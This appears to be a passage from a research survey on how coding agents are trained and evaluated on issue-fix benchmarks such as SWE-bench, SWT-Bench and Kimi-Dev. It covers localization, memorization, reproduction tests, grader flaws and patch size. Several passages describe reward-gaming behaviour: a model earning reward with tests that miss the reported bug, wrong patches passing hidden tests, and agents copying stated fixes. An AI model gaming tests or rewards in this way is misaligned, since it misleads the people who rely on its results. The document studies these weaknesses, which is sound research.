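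These clues can also point to the wrong place. A stack trace records where the program failed, which may be far from the code that caused the failure. *SweRank* (2025), which presents a system for ranking code by its relevance to an issue, describes two Lite tasks in which the search agent LocAgent probably chose functions where the problem showed up instead of where it began.

When an issue names the right file, the agent must still find the relevant lines in it. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, a study called SWE-Explore found that general coding agents usually identify the right file but cover only 14 to 19% of the lines that matter.

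Problems that don't produce an error message tend to be harder to locate. *A Benchmark for Localizing Code and Non-Code Issues in Software Projects* (2025) tested several localization methods on different types of issue. For crashes and other execution failures, the best method found the right files among its first five guesses 28% of the time. For unexpected results and enhancement requests, no method got much above 20%. Design flaws often have no single faulty line for a user to name, and the issues they caused were harder to locate than those with any other cause. On these issues, the methods scored between 5 and 16% at the level of classes and functions.

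### Finding the file without seeing the repository

To test for memorization, Liang and colleagues gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only the project's name and the issue text, with no code or list of files, and asked each for the path of one file that needed to change. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of any file in the gold patch.

OpenAI's o3 did best on Verified, with 76%. Its results on the other sets, as the paper's charts give them, were these:

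| Source of the issues | All issues | Issues with no path or import |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |
| Eleven C# projects | 30% | 18% |

The researchers distinguish memory of particular tasks from familiarity with the projects. Most of o3's decline appears when comparing old and new issues from the same projects, which suggests that it memorized particular tasks, or at least discussions of them. Part of the decline may have other causes. OpenAI's reviewers had screened Verified for clear issue descriptions, so it is fairer to compare the newer issues with the other SWE-bench tasks, where the drop is 10 points. Projects may also have moved their files since the model's training data ended.

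The seven other projects are an imperfect control. They include pandas, NumPy and PyTorch, which every large model has probably seen many times, and o3 probably needed some knowledge of the projects to name the right file in 47% of the issues without a path. The C# projects are less familiar, but they also differ in language and layout. These comparisons therefore measure how much better models know SWE-bench than other popular projects, and are weaker evidence of how models would do on code they have never seen.

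Liang and colleagues found stronger signs of memorization in the code that models write. They deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to write them again from the issue, the rest of the file and the function names. In the most extreme case, 34.9% of a model's five-token sequences on Verified matched the developers' code, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. In another test, models continued the code after seeing only the lines just before an edit, and they reproduced at least one edited passage exactly in 12 to 32% of Verified tasks. This test had no comparison set, and a short edit can be easy to guess from the lines above it.

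Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, repeated the file test with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. For comparison they used BeetleBox issues from five projects outside SWE-bench, including Ansible and LangChain, and recent issues from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. They also ran a version in which the model received a list of the repository's files. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

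| Benchmark | All gold files, issue only | At least one, issue only | At least one, with file list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 73% | 84% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 35% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% | 74% |

The paper emphasizes the first column, where Claude does about five times as well on Verified as on BeetleBox. But that measure lowers scores on benchmarks whose fixes span several files, and the large differences between the first and second columns suggest that fixes in BeetleBox and SWE-rebench often do. In the second column, Claude does about twice as well on Verified as on BeetleBox. When the model has a list of files, it does slightly better on the January issues than on Verified.

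A good part of what memory adds in these tests is exact knowledge of file paths, which an agent can get in seconds by listing the files in its repository. The 15-point gap on BeetleBox remains, but the greater difficulty of the other projects could explain it just as well as memory.

There is also direct evidence that benchmark tasks appear in training data. Prathifkumar and colleagues cite Zhou and others, who found duplicates of 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the pre-training data of StarCoder, an open code model. OpenAI likewise concluded from its audit that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems.

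### What familiar names are worth to an agent

Chen and colleagues' renaming experiment is closer to how people ordinarily use agents, because the agent can read and run the code. A program replaces each name in the project consistently, so Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The program translates everything the agent reads into the new names and translates the agent's commands back, so the real code runs unchanged.

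On Verified, renaming lowered the resolve rate from 44.6% to 37.2% for GPT-5.1, from 46.8% to 40.4% for GPT-5.4-mini, and from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Rewording the issue lowered it by 0 to 2 points. Renaming, rewording, reordering functions and rewriting code near the fault together lowered the three models' rates by 6.0 to 11.2 points. More than 80% of the extra actions that GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash took were for exploring the repository, and few were for editing or testing.

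Memory may not account for the whole loss. Renaming also removes legitimate information, since any programmer can infer from the name `QuerySet`, but not from `LedgerSuite`, that the class holds a set of queries. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues applied all the changes to 110 SWE-rebench tasks that are newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the changes, and needed only 8% more actions with them. If it had lost successes at the same rate as on Verified, it would have solved about five fewer. The result therefore favors memory as the main explanation, though the evidence is limited to one model and 19 successes.

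Familiarity with a project seems to help less when the issue is new. The best system on SWE-bench-Live, another regularly updated benchmark, resolved 22.96% of tasks from SWE-bench's projects and 18.89% of tasks from other projects, according to *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025). The other projects had less code to search, so the advantage from familiarity may be somewhat larger than 4 points.

### How much searching is left

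These counts allow a rough estimate of how often an agent has to look for the right file at all. Let m be the share of issues that contain the path, and let g be the share of the remaining issues in which a model can name the file without seeing the repository. The file is then given away or guessable in a share of tasks equal to

m + (1 − m) · g

With o3's results on Verified, this is 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.70, or about 78%. For the seven other Python projects, it is 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.47, or about 61%. The estimate assumes that an agent always recognizes a path in the issue as the right one, that finding one gold file is enough, and that o3 is typical. It also treats every correct guess as avoiding a search, although a careful agent would still open the file to check.

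Under those assumptions, finding the file takes real searching in about a fifth of Verified tasks and two fifths of tasks from other popular projects. But two thirds of Lite issues contain no clue to the function, and nine in ten contain none to the line. Issue-fix tasks therefore give agents less practice in searching a large codebase than the size of the repositories suggests, and more in reading a file closely to find what is wrong with it.

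### What leaked training tasks teach

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states the common view that reinforcement learning on such tasks teaches agents to explore and plan as well as to write code. A task can teach exploration and planning only if it leaves the agent something to explore. An issue that contains the patch gives the agent both the location of the bug and the fix.

Training sets built from real GitHub issues, such as SWE-Gym, use the same kind of text as SWE-bench. About 26% of issues contain file paths, both in SWE-bench's projects and in others, which suggests that a similar share of tasks in these training sets include the name of a file to edit. The share that state the fix is harder to estimate from SWE-bench, because it depends on how each team filtered its issues.

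A model that writes an issue text from a known code change can easily reveal too much about the change, including where it is. Scale-SWE's problem statements specify any new functions that the tests call, so they already give the agent some of what it has to write. SERA's overlap score may also encourage detail, because a teacher can reproduce a change more easily from a fuller description. Finding out how much these texts give away would require a count for each dataset, like the one Xia and colleagues did for Lite.

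Reinforcement learning on test results gives an agent the same reward for copying a stated fix as for working one out, and copying is quicker. Xia and colleagues counted 42 Lite issues that contained the full solution and 15 that proposed something different from what the developers did. An agent that always followed the proposals in these issues would match the developers about three times in four, so training on such tasks would tend to teach it to trust the user's diagnosis.

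The 15 misleading issues have the opposite effect, provided the tests reject the proposed fix, because an agent has to check the user's explanation against the code to solve them. This makes them more useful for training than their number suggests. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for hallucination in agents, tests this ability by giving agents plausible but wrong explanations. Checking the user's explanation is one of the few skills in this part of issue-fixing that agents also need for greenfield work, since people who ask for new software often propose a technical solution that doesn't suit their problem.

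A model may learn very little from some leaked tasks. Many reinforcement learning methods compare several attempts at the same task and learn from the differences in reward, so a task that the model solves every time has almost no effect on training.

Fine-tuning on a teacher's trajectories has a different problem, because the teacher may rely on what it remembers about a repository. A teacher that knows Django may open the right directory without having read anything that points there. The student learns to imitate this but may not have the same knowledge, and in an unfamiliar repository it would be guessing. Researchers who select short trajectories because they look efficient would collect more of these. Having the teacher work in a renamed repository, as Chen and colleagues did for evaluation, would force it to show the search, but the trajectories would be much longer.

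## Reproducing the failure

Before changing any code, a careful developer makes the reported failure happen on their own machine. This confirms that the bug exists, often gives clues about its cause, and provides a way to check the fix. An agent can do the same with a throwaway script or with a reproduction test, which fails on the faulty code because of the reported problem and passes after the fix.

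### From a bug report to a test

ripgrep is a command-line program that searches files for text. One option limits the number of matches, and another prints a few lines after each match. A user reported that combining the two produced more output than requested. Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SWT-Bench*, describe an agent's attempt to turn this report into a test.

The agent first has to work out the expected and the actual behavior. With a limit of one match and two lines of trailing context, ripgrep should print three lines and stop, but it keeps printing. The agent then needs an input that triggers the bug. It created an eleven-line file whose lines are a, b and c followed by alternating d's and e's, and searched it for d. The first match is on line 4, so the correct output is lines 4 to 6, which contain d, e and d.

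The agent then wrote an assertion, the part of a test that compares the actual result with the expected one. It included line numbers in the expected output but did not turn on the option that prints them. The table compares its test with a corrected version.

| Expected output in the test | Faulty code | Fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| `4:d`, `5-e`, `6:d` (agent's version) | Fails: too many lines, no line numbers | Fails: right lines, no line numbers |
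| `d`, `e`, `d` (corrected) | Fails: too many lines | Passes |

The last step, confirming that the test passes, has to wait until the agent has a fix. Both versions of the test fail on the faulty code, so checking only for a failure would not have revealed the mistake. Reading the failure message might have revealed it, because the first line of output was `d` instead of `4:d`, and the user had not complained about the first line.

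The input that triggers a bug can include conditions the user never mentions. In an issue from Day.js, a JavaScript library for dates, a user gave a timestamp from spring 2020 and said the library should describe it as "4 months ago". That was true only in the summer of 2020. In a successful run, the agent loaded the two plugins involved and set the test's clock to August 22, 2020. The faulty code then returned "Infinity years ago" and the fixed code returned the right answer. If the test used the current date, it would fail today even on correct code. In other runs on the same issue, the same agent submitted an empty test file or no test.

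A test's assertion can also be too strict. In a test for a crash in Jackson Databind, a Java library for reading and writing data, an agent reused a helper function that checks for a security warning. The fix removed the crash, but the program then reported an ordinary error without that warning, so the test still failed.

A later edit can break a good test. Users of Express, a JavaScript web framework, wanted it to catch errors thrown by asynchronous functions. An agent wrote a working test for this, but then replaced the test's asynchronous function with an ordinary one that returned a failed promise (JavaScript's object for a result that arrives later) to satisfy the project's style checker. The developers' fix covers only functions declared as asynchronous, so the rewritten test failed on the fixed code too. Express should arguably handle both cases, so whether a test fails "for the right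 reason" depends partly on which fix the developers chose.

### How SWT-Bench grades tests

*SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent the same issue and repository as SWE-bench but has it write tests instead of a patch. The grader runs these tests on the original code and again with the gold patch applied. The attempt succeeds if at least one test goes from failing to passing and none fails with the gold patch. The researchers dropped 311 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks because they could not run the gold patch without errors or the developers' own tests did not pass reliably with it.

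The ban on other failures can be harsh. For Catch2, a C++ testing framework, an agent wrote four tests that all failed before the fix and passed after it. But an existing Catch2 test compares the combined output of many tests with a saved copy. The new tests changed that output, so the comparison failed and the attempt counted as unsuccessful, even though a maintainer would have updated the saved copy.

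SWT-Bench also measures change coverage, the share of the gold patch's executable lines that the new tests run:

ΔC = (removed lines newly run + added lines newly run) / (all executable removed and added lines)

The grader checks removed lines on the original code and added lines on the fixed code. A line counts as newly run if it runs more often with the new tests than with the existing test suite alone. Suppose the fix for the tennis club's booking program removes one line and adds three. A test that runs the removed line and two of the added ones has a change coverage of 3/4. The developers' own tests average 72% change coverage on the benchmark's Lite subset.

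Change coverage distinguishes a near miss from a test unrelated to the issue. It can't replace the success rate, because a test can run the changed lines but check the wrong behavior. In Kusama and colleagues' experiments, the best system's unsuccessful attempts covered 37% of the changed lines, compared with 59% for its successful ones.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, SWE-agent with GPT-4 reproduced 15.9% of the issues in SWT-Bench Lite, or 18.5% when prompted to run its tests before submitting them. Both results were higher than the 14.1% reached by LIBRO, a system designed to reproduce bugs.

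Mündler and colleagues also tested what information helps. On 172 tasks, a model without tools succeeded 8.1% of the time. Telling it which test file to change raised the rate to 15.1%. Showing it the gold patch and the files that patch modified raised the rate only to 10.5%, and an incorrect patch helped just as much. Finding where a test belongs in the project was apparently a bigger obstacle for that model than understanding the fix.

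In early 2026, the top score on the SWT-Bench site's leaderboard was 89.1%, from a Mistral AI system, and the next best was 52.5%. The two scores may not be comparable, because the site reports results on two subsets and includes systems that write stand-alone scripts, which don't have to fit into the project's test suite.

Kusama and colleagues provide a more uniform comparison. Their benchmark has 1,963 tasks in eight programming languages, and they ran current models on 340 of them using SWT-Bench's success rule. The table shows some of the results. MOpenHands and MSWE-agent are multilingual versions of OpenHands and SWE-agent.

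| Model and harness | At least one test fails on the faulty code | At least one also passes after the fix | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 89.1% | 79.4% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, MOpenHands | 85.3% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 84.1% | 69.1% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MOpenHands | 83.8% | 64.7% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MSWE-agent | 25.6% | 13.8% | 11.8% |

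Getting a test to fail is now the easy part of reproducing a bug, and Opus 5 mostly falls short at later steps. In about 10% of tasks, it wrote a failing test, but none of its failing tests passed after the fix. In another 14%, it wrote a test that failed before the fix and passed after it, but some other test failed on the fixed code. The harness can matter more than the model, as the two DeepSeek rows show. Kusama and colleagues suggest that MOpenHands does better because it lets the model run ordinary commands and revise its tests based on the results.

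Opus 5 succeeded on 82.5% of the Python tasks (33 of 40) but only 52.5% of the C++ tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which is all Python, it fixes 97.0% of issues, according to a September 2026 leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests language models. The harness and the set of tasks differ, and models have had much more exposure to Verified, so the gap is weak evidence about whether reproducing a failure is harder than fixing it. But the two abilities do seem to vary separately between models. In *The OpenHands Index*, a comparison of models on several kinds of software work, Michelini and Neubig report that many models did well at fixing Python issues in spring 2026, while Claude models were far ahead of the rest at testing.

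### Kimi-Dev's BugFixer and TestWriter

Kimi-Dev is a 72-billion-parameter model that Moonshot AI trained both to fix bugs and to write tests that reproduce them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, call these roles BugFixer and TestWriter. In both roles, the model follows a fixed sequence of steps instead of choosing its own, as an agent would.

Both roles have to find the right file and edit it. BugFixer looks for the source file with the fault and repairs it, while TestWriter looks for the test file where a new test belongs and adds one. The team first trained the model on about 150 billion tokens, mostly from GitHub issues and code changes, and then on worked examples from another model, DeepSeek R1. After this training, the model was good at finding files, so the team used reinforcement learning only for the editing step.

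BugFixer gets a reward of 1 if its patch passes all of the developers' tests, and TestWriter gets 1 if its test fails on the original code and passes with the gold patch. Otherwise the reward is 0. An issue-fix dataset therefore already contains everything needed to reward test writing. However, Yang and colleagues saw TestWriter occasionally earn the reward with a test that did not really cover the reported problem.

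When Kimi-Dev works on a new issue, it has no gold patch or developers' tests, so the two roles check each other. The model writes 40 patches and 40 tests. The system discards any test that does not fail on the original code, then runs each remaining test file with and without each patch. A patch's score is

S = (failing tests that the patch makes pass / all failing tests) + (passing tests that still pass / all passing tests)

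where the counts cover all the remaining test files. The system submits the patch with the highest score.

Suppose two test files remain, each with one failing and ten passing tests. Patch A makes both failing tests pass but breaks one passing test in each file, so it scores 2/2 + 18/20 = 1.9. Patch B fixes only one of the failures and breaks nothing, so it scores 1/2 + 20/20 = 1.5. The system would submit patch A, even though SWE-bench's grader would reject it if the broken tests were on the pass-to-pass list.

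This method tolerates some bad tests. A test that fails on every patch, like the agent's ripgrep test, doesn't favor one patch over another, although it reduces the weight of the useful reproduction tests. A test that passes with a wrong patch does more damage. This could easily happen when the same model writes the test and the patch, because it may misread the issue the same way both times.

Kimi-Dev resolved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one patch and one test, and 60.4% with 40 of each. Some of that gain comes from having more patches to choose from, but the tests clearly help too, because three patches and three tests did better than taking the most common of 40 patches without running tests. Better tests could help more, since at least one of 30 patches was correct for 73.8% of tasks, and choosing perfectly would have resolved at least that many.

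### Issue-fix grading ignores the agent's tests

Ordinary issue-fix training has no counterpart to TestWriter's reward, because the grader scores only the patch, not any tests the agent wrote. Mündler and colleagues had to build a separate grader to evaluate agent-written tests.

The agent therefore practices reproduction whenever it chooses to, but is rewarded for it only indirectly, through its effect on the patch. In reinforcement learning, an agent that writes a careful reproduction test and then a correct patch gets the same reward as one that writes the same patch with no test. An agent that writes a useless test, ignores the result and happens to fix the bug also gets full reward, and training then makes the useless test more likely along with everything else in that attempt. A good reproduction followed by a wrong patch gets no reward. If reproducing the failure usually leads to better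 patches, training will make it more common over many attempts, but this is a much weaker signal than grading the test itself. In at least one experiment, a model's SWT-Bench score fell after training on issue-fix tasks.

The harness often determines whether the agent reproduces the failure. SWE-agent's prompt tells the model to start by trying to replicate the bug. Yang and colleagues describe a version with five stages, in which the agent explores the repository, reproduces the error with a script, edits the code, reruns the script and tests edge cases. Such a prompt largely settles whether the agent reproduces the bug and leaves it to decide how. A high rate of reproduction in its trajectories would mostly show that it follows instructions.

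### Does reproducing first lead to better fixes?

A good test of this would compare attempts at the same task, some where the agent triggered the failure before its first edit and some where it didn't. Comparing across tasks could mislead, because bugs that are easy to reproduce may also be easy to fix. It is also hard to tell from existing figures how often agents reproduce the failure before editing, since Tamoyan and colleagues' count of turns before the first edit doesn't separate reproduction from searching and reading.

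Mündler and colleagues tested whether SWE-agent fixed the same issues that it could reproduce, using separate runs for each task. Of 276 issues, it reproduced 44 and fixed 50. Seven issues were in both groups, close to the 8 or so expected if the two were unrelated. So success at writing a test for an issue did not predict success at fixing it, at least for SWE-agent with GPT-4, which had low scores on both tasks.

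They also used the generated tests as a filter, keeping a patch only if it passed every test. Of the patches kept, 47.8% were correct, more than twice the share without the filter. But the filter also threw out about 80% of the correct patches, leaving only about ten of SWE-agent's 50, so the sample is small. The two results are compatible because an issue that an agent can reproduce may be no easier to fix, but a patch that passes a good reproduction test is more likely to be correct.

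Yang and colleagues provide some evidence from complete agent runs. They fine-tuned Kimi-Dev on 5,016 SWE-agent trajectories and had another model label the stage of each turn. Over three runs on Verified, the agent's first repair, made before it reran any tests, was correct in 605 cases. By the end of the runs, the number had risen by 113, so about 16% of the final successes came from work after the first repair. They caution that this gain combines the effects of writing tests, rerunning them and rethinking the fix.

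Agents can also fail to fix a bug because they cannot reproduce it. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 150 Verified issues that at least one of three tools had failed to solve, and listed failed reproduction among the types of failure. The team then added a second agent to review and redirect the first, and the pair solved 24 of 108 issues that OpenHands had failed to solve. The improvement was greatest for failures in the checking stage, including failed reproductions. A second try without a reviewer might also have solved some of the 24, so the reviewer may account for only part of the improvement.

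Reproducing the bug is certainly no guarantee, as SWE-agent and OpenHands showed on django-11964 when they went on to edit the wrong code.

### Testing software that does not exist yet

Greenfield projects require much of the same work. Someone writing tests for the tennis club's booking site also has to turn a vague statement into a precise expected result, set up the right conditions and avoid checking irrelevant details. A test checking that members can book up to seven days ahead needs a fixed clock, as the Day.js test did.

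Issue-fix datasets contain some practice at testing new behavior, because some issues request features. Kusama and colleagues break down the results for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by type of issue. They see no consistent pattern across languages and harnesses, but the groups within each language are small. Adding them up, and leaving out TypeScript, which had only bug fixes, gives these success rates:

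| Harness | Bug fixes (161 tasks) | New features (80 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| MSWE-agent | 43% | 34% |
| MOpenHands | 47% | 34% |
| Codex | 44% | 29% |

Tests for new features succeeded less often with all three harnesses, probably because the agent has to guess how the developers' version will behave and what any new functions or options will be called. On a greenfield project the agent can choose the names itself, so it also makes some of the design decisions when it writes a test before the code.

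Other parts of reproduction need an existing failure. A bug report describes what the program did, and the agent can run the program to check. When the agent is writing a new program, it has nothing to run and often no statement of the expected result. For example, if no one has told the agent whether a member who cancels an hour before the game should still be charged, it has to decide that itself to write the test.

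The fail-to-pass rule also loses most of its value. Before the booking site exists, every test of it fails, including one that only checks whether the booking module loads. That test passes as soon as someone creates an empty file with the right name, so it would count as a success under SWT-Bench's rule. Judging a test for new software requires running it against versions of the program that work but contain a mistake, such as a booking site that lets two members reserve the same court. SWE-smith already plants bugs in working repositories to create issue-fix tasks, and the same technique could grade an agent's tests for new code once a correct version exists.

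## Writing a small patch that passes hidden tests

Once an agent knows where the fault is, the edit is usually short. The median gold patch in SWE-bench is about 15 lines. Patches also differ in how scattered they are, which can be measured by counting *hunks*, or blocks of changed lines with unchanged code around them. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) examines 424 tasks on which the developers' patches averaged 38.7 lines, in 2.5 hunks and 1.26 files. Their patches for hard tasks were about six times as long as those for easy ones.

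Only 71 of the 500 gold patches in SWE-bench Verified change more than one file, judging by the success rates that Liu and colleagues report for single-file and multi-file fixes. Patches in training sets vary more in size. The median Scale-SWE patch changes three files, while each SWE-smith gold patch undoes a bug planted by a program, so its size depends on how the program planted the bug.

### Why the tests favor local changes

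In a typical task, pass-to-pass tests far outnumber fail-to-pass tests. Once an agent has fixed the reported problem, further changes can lower its score but not raise it. Suppose each extra edit has a 2% chance of breaking a tested behavior. Ten such edits reduce the chance of a full pass to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, however much they improve the code.

Restructuring code can make an agent fail because tests call existing functions by name. An agent that renames or moves a function can update every caller and the project's tests, but the grader then restores the developers' test files, which still use the old name, and the task fails. A developer making the same change would update those tests in the same pull request.

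This pressure comes only from the tests the grader runs, so an edit that breaks a distant part of the project may go unpenalized.

A misleading name, a copied function or a special case that belongs elsewhere makes code harder to maintain but doesn't lower a patch's score on the hidden tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) cites a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests.

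### Which edits agents find hard

In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) tested how well a task's properties predict whether an agent will solve it. They used a public collection of trajectories in which Qwen3-Coder-480B, working in the OpenHands harness, attempted each task up to eight times. Their sample has 45,769 tasks from 1,553 repositories. The agent solved 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt, 32.5% on none, and the other 17.7% on only some.

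For each task, the researchers calculated 54 features. Some describe the gold patch, such as its number of hunks. Others describe the repository, such as its number of files. The rest describe the wording of the issue, such as its length and number of ambiguous pronouns. The researchers trained a statistical model on four fifths of the tasks to predict whether the agent would solve a task at least once, and tested it on the rest.

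They measured the statistical model's success by AUC, the area under the curve. This is the probability that the statistical model rates a randomly chosen task the agent solved as a more likely success than a randomly chosen task the agent never solved. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Features used | Number of features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the issue | 27 | 0.599 |
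| Repository | 14 | 0.839 |
| Gold patch | 13 | 0.846 |
| Gold patch and repository | 27 | 0.861 |
| All | 54 | 0.863 |

The gold patch alone predicts success almost as well as all the inputs together. The number of lines it deletes, the number of hunks, and the average gap between hunks influence the predictions most, and higher values of each go with a lower chance of success. Replacing a line counts as deleting one and adding one, so the number of deleted lines reflects how much existing code the patch changes or removes.

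Wording adds almost nothing overall, but it matters more for tasks of medium difficulty. A wording feature was one of the five strongest influences for 70% of tasks whose predicted chance of success was close to average, compared with 7% of the hardest tenth of tasks.

Agents also do worse on real issues when the fix changes more than one file. Liu and colleagues found that three systems built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 55–58% of the Verified tasks whose gold patch changes one file, but only 11–25% of the others.

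The study is limited to one model in one harness and mostly to Python projects. About four fifths of the tasks come from SWE-smith, so their bugs are synthetic, but the paper doesn't list this as a limitation. If synthetic bugs are easier to fix than real ones, any feature that helps to tell the two apart will predict success for that reason alone.

The repository result needs extra caution because the researchers divided the data by task, not by project. The average project contributes about 29 tasks, so the same project can appear in both the training and the test data. A model could use the number of files to identify a project and then predict that project's success rate in the training data, without having learned anything general about large repositories.

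Nor is a task necessarily difficult because the agent never solved it. Its tests may reject correct patches.

### Wrong patches that pass

Wang and colleagues ran each project's full test suite on patches that three tools had written and that had passed Verified's tests. On average, 7.8% of these patches failed a test that the gold patch passed, which lowered the tools' resolve rates by 4.5 percentage points. In django-13279, for example, CodeStory's patch restored an older way of encoding session data, but it seems to have been incompatible with Django's existing decoding function. The test that revealed this was in a file the grader doesn't run.

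The researchers then had a language model write tests that would pass with one patch, the tool's or the gold one, and fail with the other. These tests found a difference in behavior for 29.6% of the passing patches. Such a difference is not always an error, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify what the program should do.

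From this sample, they estimate that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates resolve rates by about 6 points. They counted none of the 51 undecided patches as wrong, so the true share could be considerably higher. The rate may also differ for current models, since the three tools are much weaker than today's agents.

Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else, as in sympy-22714. Six fixed the problem only for some inputs. Across all 77 patches, the difference came from an extra change the tool made in 21 cases and from a change it left out in only 4.

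### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also reject correct patches, typically because they check a detail that isn't in the issue, such as the name of a new class. In 2026, OpenAI audited two widely used benchmarks for such flaws.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro in place of Verified. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or the issue description in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that had given a model trouble.

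A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks could score no more than about 84%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% on Vals AI's leaderboard, so it failed only about 15 tasks and must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. Most correct patches may still pass the tests on some of these tasks. Otherwise, the model either guessed details that the issue left out or remembered them from training.

SWE-bench Pro has similar problems. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced it as a harder benchmark with code that models had not seen. Later in 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark because tasks taken from real projects were too strict, too vague or misleading. The 30%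 therefore covers both poor descriptions and unfair tests, so it is not the rate at which the grader rejects correct patches.

Training sets built from pull requests probably contain both kinds of error, often with less human review than Verified had. A grader with these errors rewards some wrong patches. It also gives no reward for a correct patch when a test requires a name that the issue doesn't give, so training favors attempts that happen to guess what the developers wrote. Scale-SWE avoids some of this guessing by specifying new functions in the problem statement.

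### Do agents write minimal patches?

Coding agents' patches change more lines than developers' patches do, although agents might be expected to write unusually small patches if issue-fix training rewards local edits. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared successful patches by 28 systems on the Verified leaderboard with the developers' gold patches. Every system changed more lines on average, and the median system changed 122% more.

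But the comparison is uneven because SWE-bench separates the developers' tests from the gold patch, while an agent's patch may include new tests and leftover scripts. The most extreme system's patches averaged about 150 times the size of the developers', and 320 of its 341 successful patches contained such files.

Goel and colleagues ran 18 recent models on Verified in GitHub's Copilot CLI harness. They divided the number of lines in each successful patch by the number in the gold patch, counting tests and code separately.

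| Lines counted | Median model | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| All files | 2.33 | 0.94–5.10 |
| All except test files | 1.09 | 0.79–2.03 |
| Code only | 0.86 | 0.72–1.36 |

So most of the excess is tests, and the code itself is about as long as the developers' code.

The researchers also checked whether the code was necessary by removing one block of changes at a time from each patch and rerunning the grading tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. Suppose a patch contains a fix, an extra type check, a debugging message and a renamed variable. If the tests fail only when the fix is removed, one block in four is needed. The average share of needed blocks was 0.887 for the agents and 0.864 for the developers.

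A stricter check reverses the order, with 0.925 for agents and 0.970 for developers. This check also counts a block as needed if it changes the program's behavior in the same way as the developers' patch. That favors the developers, because any behavior change in their own code matches by definition. When every change in behavior counts as needed, the figures are 0.978 for agents and 0.970 for developers. Overall, the agents don't seem to write much more or less surplus code than the developers.

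These results suggest that agents write short patches on Verified because the tasks are small, rather than out of habit. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks that mostly ask for new features, the agents' patches had about six times as many blocks as on Verified. But neither study compared the same model before and after issue-fix training, so neither can show how the training affected patch size.

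Asking for a small patch may not help much. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, systems prompted to make minimal changes wrote patches that were on average 209% larger than the gold patch, against 191% for systems without that instruction. The systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the instruction's effect.

Training for brevity worked better. Luo and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to shorten finished patches, using 5,540 examples, mostly long patches paired with shorter ones. When applied to the output of four systems, the model reduced the average excess from 242% to 4%, and in nearly every setting the systems resolved at least as many tasks as before. Models can evidently learn to write concise patches when they are trained to do so, but grading based only on tests doesn't reward brevity.

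If a length penalty were added to the test score, an agent could raise its score by leaving out behavior that no test checks. Tests are a poor guide to what can be cut. Goel and colleagues found that a third of the code blocks in developers' patches could be removed without failing a grading test, yet 84% of the removable blocks they probed affected the program's behavior. They also automatically pruned agents' patches, removing any block that neither the agent's own tests nor the repository's existing tests required. This removed two thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and about one patch in nine no longer solved its task.

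### When the task calls for restructuring

The evidence fits a different habit somewhat better, that of adding code around what already exists. The successful patches in Luo and colleagues' study had 44% more cyclomatic complexity (a count of the separate paths through the code) than the developers' patches. Of the blocks of agent code that Goel and colleagues' tests marked as unneeded, 45% changed behavior that the developers had left alone. In django-13449, one of the failures Liu and colleagues describe, an agent ignored a method Django provides for database-specific code and rewrote the logic from scratch.

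An extra condition may do little harm in a small fix, but it does more harm when the existing structure no longer suits the task. Suppose the tennis club's program checks whether a court is free separately in the website, the phone app and a staff tool, and the club now wants to close courts for maintenance. A local patch adds the same condition in all three places, while a restructuring moves the check into one function and deletes the three old versions.

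Both patches can pass the same tests, but after the local patch, the next rule, such as a limit on bookings by junior members, will again need three edits. An agent that misses the edit in the phone app will let juniors book past their limit there. New rules come up constantly when someone builds a program from scratch, because nobody knows all of them when writing the first version. How well agents restructure code on request is a question about architecture, but a typical issue-fix task doesn't include such a request.

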